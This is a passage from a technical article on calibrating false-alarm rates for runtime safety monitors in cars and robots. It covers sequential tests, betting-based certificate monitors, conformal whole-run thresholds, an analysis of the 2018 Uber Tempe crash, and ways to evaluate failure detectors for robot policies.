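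Wu and Siegmund found that when the length is unknown, the moving average's power depends heavily on its window width. They recommend an exponentially weighted average, which performed as well as a test that searches over many possible lengths and was easier to compute. All of these comparisons used independent, normally distributed observations, so the ranking may differ on recorded drives.

### A test with a fixed alarm budget

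Few published tests of learned monitors set the alarm rate first and then measure how much the monitor catches. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) do so in *PROVIA*, for a system that watches people cook or assemble things through a head-mounted camera and warns them of mistakes. They set budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 false alarm per minute of correct work (6, 30 and 60 an hour). For each budget, they chose the threshold on validation recordings and froze it before scoring the test recordings.

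PROVIA estimates the probability of a mistake in each step of the work and adds up the evidence with the Shiryaev–Roberts rule. This rule is similar to CUSUM, but it sums over all possible starting points of the change instead of using the most likely one.

Wen and colleagues also ran three rules that don't use the video, only the position or timing of a step, or how often people made mistakes at that point in the training recordings. The table gives the share of mistakes PROVIA detected, then the share the best of those three rules detected at the same budget.

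| Recordings | 0.1 a minute | 0.5 a minute | 1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainCook4D (cooking) | 15%, against 10% | 60%, against 53% | 84%, against 83% |
| HoloAssist (mixed tasks) | 3%, against 2% | 12%, against 6% | 21%, against 14% |
| IndustReal (assembly) | 10%, against 29% | 39%, against 59% | 67%, against 88% |

The 84% for cooking is only slightly higher than the 83% reached by a rule without a camera. On the assembly recordings, PROVIA did worse than the rules without a camera at every budget. Its thresholds there were based on only four mistakes in the validation recordings, and the test set had 17.

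The false-alarm budget did not carry over exactly to the test recordings either. At the threshold chosen for 0.1 false alarms a minute, PROVIA raised 0.075 a minute on the cooking recordings, 0.093 on the mixed tasks and 0.126 on the assembly. Developers of a car monitor should expect a similar difference between the drives used to set the threshold and later driving, and should choose a threshold for a rate somewhat below what drivers will accept.

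Wen and colleagues also report delays at 0.5 false alarms a minute. The useful deadline here is the start of the next step. On the cooking recordings, the median alarm came 9.3 seconds after the mistake had ended, but 82% of the detections still came before the next step. On the mixed tasks, the median delay was 0.5 seconds, and 89% of the detections came before the next step. These figures cover only the mistakes that PROVIA detected. On the mixed tasks it detected 12% of them, so only about one mistake in nine led to a warning before the next step.

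A cook can tolerate 30 needless warnings an hour more easily than a driver can tolerate 30 needless brakings. PROVIA's results at its strictest limit, six false alarms an hour, are the most relevant to a vehicle, and they are weak. They come from a much harder recognition task than comparing radar with camera, but they illustrate how much limiting false alarms can lower the detection rate.

### A limit on ever raising a false alarm

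CUSUM will raise a false alarm sooner or later, however high its threshold. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that limits the probability of ever raising one, however long it runs. It checks whether a mathematical guarantee about a control system still holds once the system is in use, so it does not monitor perception.

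In one example, a robot moves one centimetre towards its target at each step with probability three quarters and slips back one centimetre with probability one quarter. It gets half a centimetre closer per step on average, which proves that it will eventually arrive. The distance to the target serves as a supermartingale certificate, a quantity that must fall on average for the guarantee to hold. On a slope the robot may slip more often, and the guarantee may no longer apply.

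The monitor tests the guarantee by betting against it. It starts with one unit of wealth and scores each step, +3/4 for a slip and −1/4 for a step forward, so the scores average zero as long as the slip rate is one quarter. It chooses a stake before each step, then multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × score. While the guarantee holds, no choice of stakes makes the wealth grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Raising the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm probability for the whole run to at most 5%.

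The drawback is a long delay. Giacobbe and colleagues ran 50 simulations of each setting and compared several betting strategies. In a building whose heating lost 12% more than the design assumed, the quickest strategy detected the extra loss in every run, with a median delay of 732 observations. When the extra loss was 8%, the median was 3,043. In a system of tanks, the best strategy made a detection in 34 of 50 runs, with a median delay of 28,507. At 10 observations a second, these delays would last 73 seconds, 5 minutes and 48 minutes. When a controller lost only 5% of its strength, every strategy missed the change in more than half the runs.

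Their theory explains why weak violations take so long to detect. If a violation gives an average score of at least ε and the monitor keeps a constant stake of ε/2, the number of observations needed for a likely alarm is proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. For a 95% chance of detection with all of the starting wealth available, the bound is about 190 observations for ε = 0.5 and 4,800 for ε = 0.1 (calculated from their formula). These are guaranteed bounds, and the real delay is often shorter.

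Such a monitor could help detect slow changes, such as a camera drifting out of alignment over weeks, but it is far too slow to catch a missed vehicle within a two-second deadline.

One advantage is that the false-alarm limit does not require independent observations. It only requires the expected score at each step to be zero or less, given everything that came before. Lasting false alarms break this condition if the score compares every flag with the overall rate of 1%. When r is 0.9, the frame after a false alarm has a 90% chance of being another false alarm, so its expected score is positive even without a violation. The score would have to compare that frame with 90% instead.

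### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms.

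The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then entered "action suppression", holding back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during that second. Uber told the investigators it was concerned about the system identifying hazards that did not exist and making the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

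The car's own data show what happened (speeds converted from miles per hour):

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Lidar classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | New classification as a bicycle, which the system expects to stay out of the car's path |
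| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Back to "other", partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Suppression ends; a warning sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, and action suppression took up one second of that. In the other 0.2 seconds the vehicle would cover less than four metres, too little for any braking to matter.

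Removing the suppression alone would probably not have prevented the collision. At the moment of recognition the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If the brakes had started at once and built up at the permitted 5 m/s³, the car would still have been doing about 56 km/h at impact instead of 63 (calculated from the recorded speeds). Braking at 7 m/s² from the first instant would have lowered that to about 28 km/h, but real brakes take time to reach full force. The system was also designed not to brake at maximum force just to reduce the severity of a collision it could not avoid.

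The system lost far more time before the emergency. The car was roughly 108 metres away when it first detected the pedestrian, and a steady deceleration of 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history and could not calculate that she was moving across the road. These changes kept resetting the path prediction, much as one quiet frame can reset a counter to zero. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

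There was a reasonable case for a delay. Needless hard braking at 70 km/h can cause a rear-end crash, the software was still in development, and a person whose job was to watch the road was supposed to handle emergencies. A one-second check does little harm when the hazard appears far ahead. But the suppression lasted one second however much time was left, and it started only when gentle braking could no longer help, so it always delayed braking in the most urgent cases. It also didn't alert the operator when it began. Even a false alert would have done little harm, since it would not have changed the car's motion.

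The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, not the suppression. She failed to do so because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she looked up about one second before impact. The investigators judged that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and they traced all three to the company's safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

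The board concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It concluded the same about switching off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, which removed a second, independent source of alarms. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available again while its own system was driving, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and let the car brake at the permitted maximum even if that could only reduce the force of the impact.

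## Count alarms when the vehicle or robot reacts to them

Replaying a filter over recorded drives can change the alarms but not the driving. In a live drive, an alarm that makes the car brake also changes the rest of the drive, so a recording made with the fallback switched off may give the wrong number of alarms.

### How the fallback changes the count

Suppose a car's radar picks up a steel bridge, and the monitor raises an alarm when the car, at its current speed, would reach the echo within three seconds. The alarm clears when the echo is more than four seconds away. With the fallback off, a car travelling at 50 km/h has one three-second false alarm. With the fallback on, the car brakes at 3 m/s². After 3.7 seconds it has slowed to about 10 km/h, the echo is four seconds away and the brakes release. The car then accelerates at 1.5 m/s², and the alarm returns 0.4 seconds later. The brakes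 keep switching on and off as the car creeps towards the bridge.

A fallback can also lower the count. If a monitor raises two false alarms an hour at random times, ten one-hour drives with the fallback off contain about 20. If the fallback ends each drive at its first alarm, the ten drives contain about 8.6 alarms in 4.3 hours of driving. Dividing by the hours driven still gives two an hour, but dividing by the ten planned hours gives 0.86. If most false alarms come late in a drive, for example at dusk, dividing by the hours driven also gives too low a rate, because few drives last that long.

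Testers also can't observe the harm that the fallback prevents. When the car brakes and nothing happens, labels can show whether the detector had missed a vehicle, but not whether the car would have crashed without braking. A tester who counts an alarm as correct only if a near-crash follows would record many successful interventions as false alarms.

Until the first alarm, however, the drive is the same whether the fallback is on or off. Recordings made with it off therefore still show when the first alarm comes and what share of drives have one.

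### Silent running, replay and paired simulation

In silent running, the monitor records its alarms on a real vehicle or robot, but nothing reacts to them. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested a failure monitor this way on a two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. It then ran the competing monitors on the same recordings, so every monitor was tested on the same attempts at each task. Silent running cannot show what a stop would have achieved. On a road it also needs a driver to prevent crashes, and each time the driver intervenes, the rest of the drive changes, as it would with a fallback.

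Replaying a run from a saved state can show what happens both with and without a reaction. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They saved the complete simulation state every 8 or 10 steps of 1,562 runs. From many of these states they restarted the run several times, either letting the robot continue or first making it carry out a fixed recovery script, for a total of 128,340 restarts. In the script, the robot pauses, releases any object it holds and backs away. To check the method, they replayed 3,000 saved states without any change, and every replay reproduced the original movement exactly.

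Paired simulation is simpler than replay. The tester runs each scenario twice from the same starting position with the same random numbers, once with the fallback and once without. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm with a protective stop. Comparing the two runs shows what one alarm achieved, while replay also shows whether an earlier alarm would have done better. Both methods depend on how realistically the simulator models the fallback, including its delays and side effects.

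### The chance of a false alarm in a whole run

If the first alarm ends the run, the relevant measure is the per-run false-alarm probability, the chance that a run in which nothing goes wrong contains at least one alarm. This probability depends on how long the run and the alarms last.

For illustration, take a run of 220 steps and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per step. If steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.999^220, or about 20%. If alarms last 20 steps on average, r is 0.95, and the two-state chain gives

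1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)^219

where q, the chance that an alarm starts after a quiet step, is about 0.00005. The result is about 1.2%. Conversely, a developer who wants at most 5% per run can allow a per-step rate of only 0.023% if steps are independent, but about 0.43% if alarms last 20 steps.

Doubling the run to 440 steps raises the two probabilities to about 36% and 2.3%. A per-run figure therefore needs the run length next to it, and one from a 15-second robot task gives little information about an hour of driving.

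### Thresholds set for the whole run

Some monitors use conformal prediction to set their threshold for the whole run directly. Suppose a developer records the highest score from each of 19 successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others, so a threshold at the highest of the 19 scores limits the per-run false-alarm probability to 5%. This holds however the steps within a run depend on one another, because each run counts once.

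*SAFE* (2025) applies a version of this with a threshold that changes during the run. Its monitor estimates the likelihood of failure from the internal values of a vision-language-action model, and an alarm either aborts the run or hands control to a person. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of threshold in its monitor, FIPER. FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for uncertainty about the next movements, cross their separate thresholds at the same time. The combined false-alarm probability therefore cannot exceed the limit for either score.

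Setting a separate threshold for each moment of a run does not limit the share of runs with a false alarm. Liu and colleagues tried both methods on their image-based detector, with targets from 5% to 25%. With separate thresholds, the detector raised a false alarm in about 70% of the successful runs of OpenVLA, one of the robot models, compared with about 21% with a whole-run threshold (both calculated from their published scores). The whole-run threshold worked best when it varied with the share of the run completed, which a working robot would have to estimate because it does not know in advance how long a run will last.

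A limit for the whole run still holds only in conditions like those of the calibration runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a monitor in the style of *SAFE* and chose its threshold on validation runs to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On tasks outside the training data, one version of the monitor gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs, averaged over three training repeats. A much simpler signal, the time since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre, had a rate of 7.25% against the same 5% target, but its test runs came from familiar tasks.

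### A limit that needs no calibration runs

Cao and colleagues avoid calibration runs by testing a mathematical guarantee. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If the function starts at 0.02, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most 2%. Engineers often train these functions from data, so they may rise on average in use.

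The monitor tests that condition with the same betting method as Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor, using the change in the barrier function as the score for each step. Its evidence, which corresponds to their monitor's wealth, starts at 1. While the condition holds, the average evidence when the monitor stops is at most 1. The chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the run lasts, a result called Ville's inequality.

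The experiments measured the alarm rate on small simulated systems, using 1,000 starting states with 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each. In one system with a valid certificate, at most 0.9% of the runs from any starting state had false alarms, under the 5% limit. Another system had no false alarms.

The limit covers alarms raised while the certificate is valid, but an alarm can be needless even when the certificate is invalid. In one test, a disturbance to an oscillating system made its certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the runs, yet the system never left its safe region. All those alarms were correct about the certificate, but stopping the system would not have prevented any safety violation.

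The limit also applies to each run separately. If a robot makes 20 independent runs a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 64%. To keep the daily chance below 5%, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the limit among the runs, which raises the threshold from 20 to 400 and makes the monitor slower to detect real problems.

### What stopping the robot achieved

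In the paired runs, a robot arm controlled by the model π0.5 did three household tasks, such as opening a drawer. Cao and colleagues introduced faults that turned its movement commands in the wrong direction or pushed its hand sideways. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace within 300 steps, or 15 seconds. Without a stop, it did so in 83 of 180 faulty runs (46%). They tried three thresholds, all ending at 10 (calculated from their formula where needed):

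| Threshold on the evidence | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the workspace despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 76% | 11% |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 73% | 22% |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 35% | 36% |

The constant and rising thresholds raised alarms in nearly the same share of runs, but the rising one prevented about 20 more exits because its alarms came earlier. The arm still sometimes left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

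The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault, at any setting. That is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, so it does not show that the looser 27% limit is harmless. The 180 faulty runs shared 30 starting positions, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would.

The pairs also show how many stops were unnecessary for keeping the arm in the workspace. With the rising threshold, 137 faulty runs had an alarm, but the arm would have left the workspace in only 83 faulty runs if nothing had stopped it, so at least 54 of the stops were unnecessary. They had little effect on task completion, because a faulty robot seldom finished its task anyway. It completed 12 of the 180 runs without the stop and 10 with it.

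### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for the point of recovery, the last saved state from which the robot still had at least an even chance of success. In their hardest test with the OpenVLA-OFT model, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them contained such a state if the robot continued as before, compared with 33 if it used the recovery script. With weakened versions of the model, however, fewer failed runs were recoverable with the script than without it, so a fallback may not help.

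When the robot simply continued, every monitor raised its alarm after the last chance to recover in more than half of the episodes where both times could be measured. An alarm at a random moment was also too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures. The chance to recover often ended early, at a median of step 44 of 220 in the hardest test, so a monitor's share of late alarms should be compared with the share for random alarms.

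They then calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm reduced the total penalty, counting 1 for a reset and 0.1 for the time a typical successful run takes. In the hardest test, 13.7% of runs failed, and the signal based on time since the last movement caught 88% of them, at step 133 on average. Stopping there rather than at step 220 reduces the penalty by about 0.09. A false alarm adds about 1.24, because the robot has to start again and may then fail. Stopping at alarms therefore reduces the total penalty only if the monitor raises false alarms in at most 1% of successful runs, and it raised them in 7.25%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only 2.8% to 3.3%.

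The result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. All the failed runs in the study were timeouts, in which the robot ran out of steps, so a failure only wasted time and required a reset. If each failure also caused damage as bad as one reset, and stopping at the alarm prevented that damage, the same monitor would break even with false alarms in about 11% of successful runs (calculated by adding the damage to the study's formula), and it would be worth using. A road collision does far more harm than that, so the 1% should not become a target for cars. The formula can be used for a car, given estimates of how often violations happen and how bad a crash and a needless braking are.

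### How early the alarm comes

SAFE, FIPER and ReAP all learn or calibrate from runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. To measure how early an alarm comes, Liu and colleagues follow Römer and colleagues in dividing the time of the first alarm by the length of the run and counting a missed failure as 1.

The score depends on the time limit because it is the alarm's frame number divided by that limit. In one test set, failed runs last 535 frames, so an alarm at frame 200 scores 0.37. With a limit of 1,000 frames, the same alarm would score 0.20 and look much earlier.

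Run length can also make a monitor look better at recognising failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed run lasted 220 steps and successful ones ended sooner, so a score that only counted steps reached a perfect 1.000. The signal based on time since the last movement scored 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 when they compared runs over an early part of each task. The version of *SAFE* that adds up a positive number at every step could have the same problem, because its score can only grow as the run goes on.

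Lead time, the gap between the alarm and the start of the failure, is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but it requires a label for when the failure starts. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to label it. The model processed every 25th frame to estimate where the failure began, then every third frame within 30 frames of that estimate. The second pass could not correct a first estimate that was more than 30 frames off. The table gives their results for OpenVLA, averaged over the five false-alarm targets, and the last column is calculated from their scores.

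| Monitor | Failures detected, of 75 | Average lead, as a share of the run | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, recurrent network | 12 | 0.10 early | 11% |
| *SAFE*, summed scores | 37 | 0.05 late | 12% |
| FIPER, by Römer and colleagues | 51 | 0.49 late | 7% |
| ReAP, by Liu and colleagues | 61 | 0.08 early | 27% |

The monitor with the longest average lead missed 63 of the 75 failures, which is possible because the average includes only the failures a monitor detected. ReAP detected the most failures, but it raised false alarms in over a quarter of the successful runs. Its lead of 0.08 is about 43 frames. With π0, another robot model, its lead was 0.045, or about 24 frames, which is less than the 30 frames by which the second look could move a label. Whether ReAP warned before the failures began with π0 therefore depends on how accurate the labels are.

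A monitor can also easily gain lead time by raising an alarm in almost every run. With π0, a monitor called Diff-DAgger had the longest average lead, 12% of the run, and detected 59 of 60 failures. By the same calculation, it raised a false alarm in 93% of the successful runs.

*FailureSpot* (2026) instead scores each timestep and compares the average time a monitor detects failures with the average time they began. These averages can match even if no alarm is on time, for example when half the alarms come 50 steps early and half come 50 steps late. Reporting the difference for each run, and listing missed failures separately, avoids this problem.

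### Latching and reset

Latching an alarm means keeping it on until a stated condition resets it. In the bridge example, a latch would keep the brakes on until the driver confirmed that the road was clear. The drive would then contain one alarm instead of a series, but the car would be left standing in front of the bridge. Cao and colleagues' protective stop locks the arm until the end of the run, which limits each run to one alarm.

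If the fallback can release on its own, the tester needs a rule for a second alarm in the same situation. If the brakes come on eight times before one bridge, the driver experiences eight needless brakings, but an engineer looking for the cause has one fault to find. The tester should report both the number of times the fallback came on and the number of separate situations that caused it. A rule that merges alarms by time alone can split one situation in two if the car waits before moving off, so the rule should also require the car to have passed the object or place that caused the alarm before counting a new situation.

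The monitor also needs a rule for resetting its score. A score that only adds up positive numbers can't fall back below a fixed threshold, so the alarm would return as soon as the fallback ended. With Cao and colleagues' monitor, setting the evidence back to 1 after a stop solves this, but each restart then has its own chance of a false alarm. With a 5% limit for each start, a run with two restarts can have up to a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. A monitor that measures the time since the robot last moved should pause while the fallback is active, because it would otherwise keep counting during a protective stop and could cause the next alarm.

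The false-alarm rate should exclude time spent in the fallback from its denominator. If a car raises two false alarms per hour of driving and each one stops it for five minutes, a ten-hour shift contains about 8.6 hours of driving and 17 false alarms. Dividing by the whole shift gives 1.7 an hour, and longer stops would lower that rate further without any improvement in the monitor.
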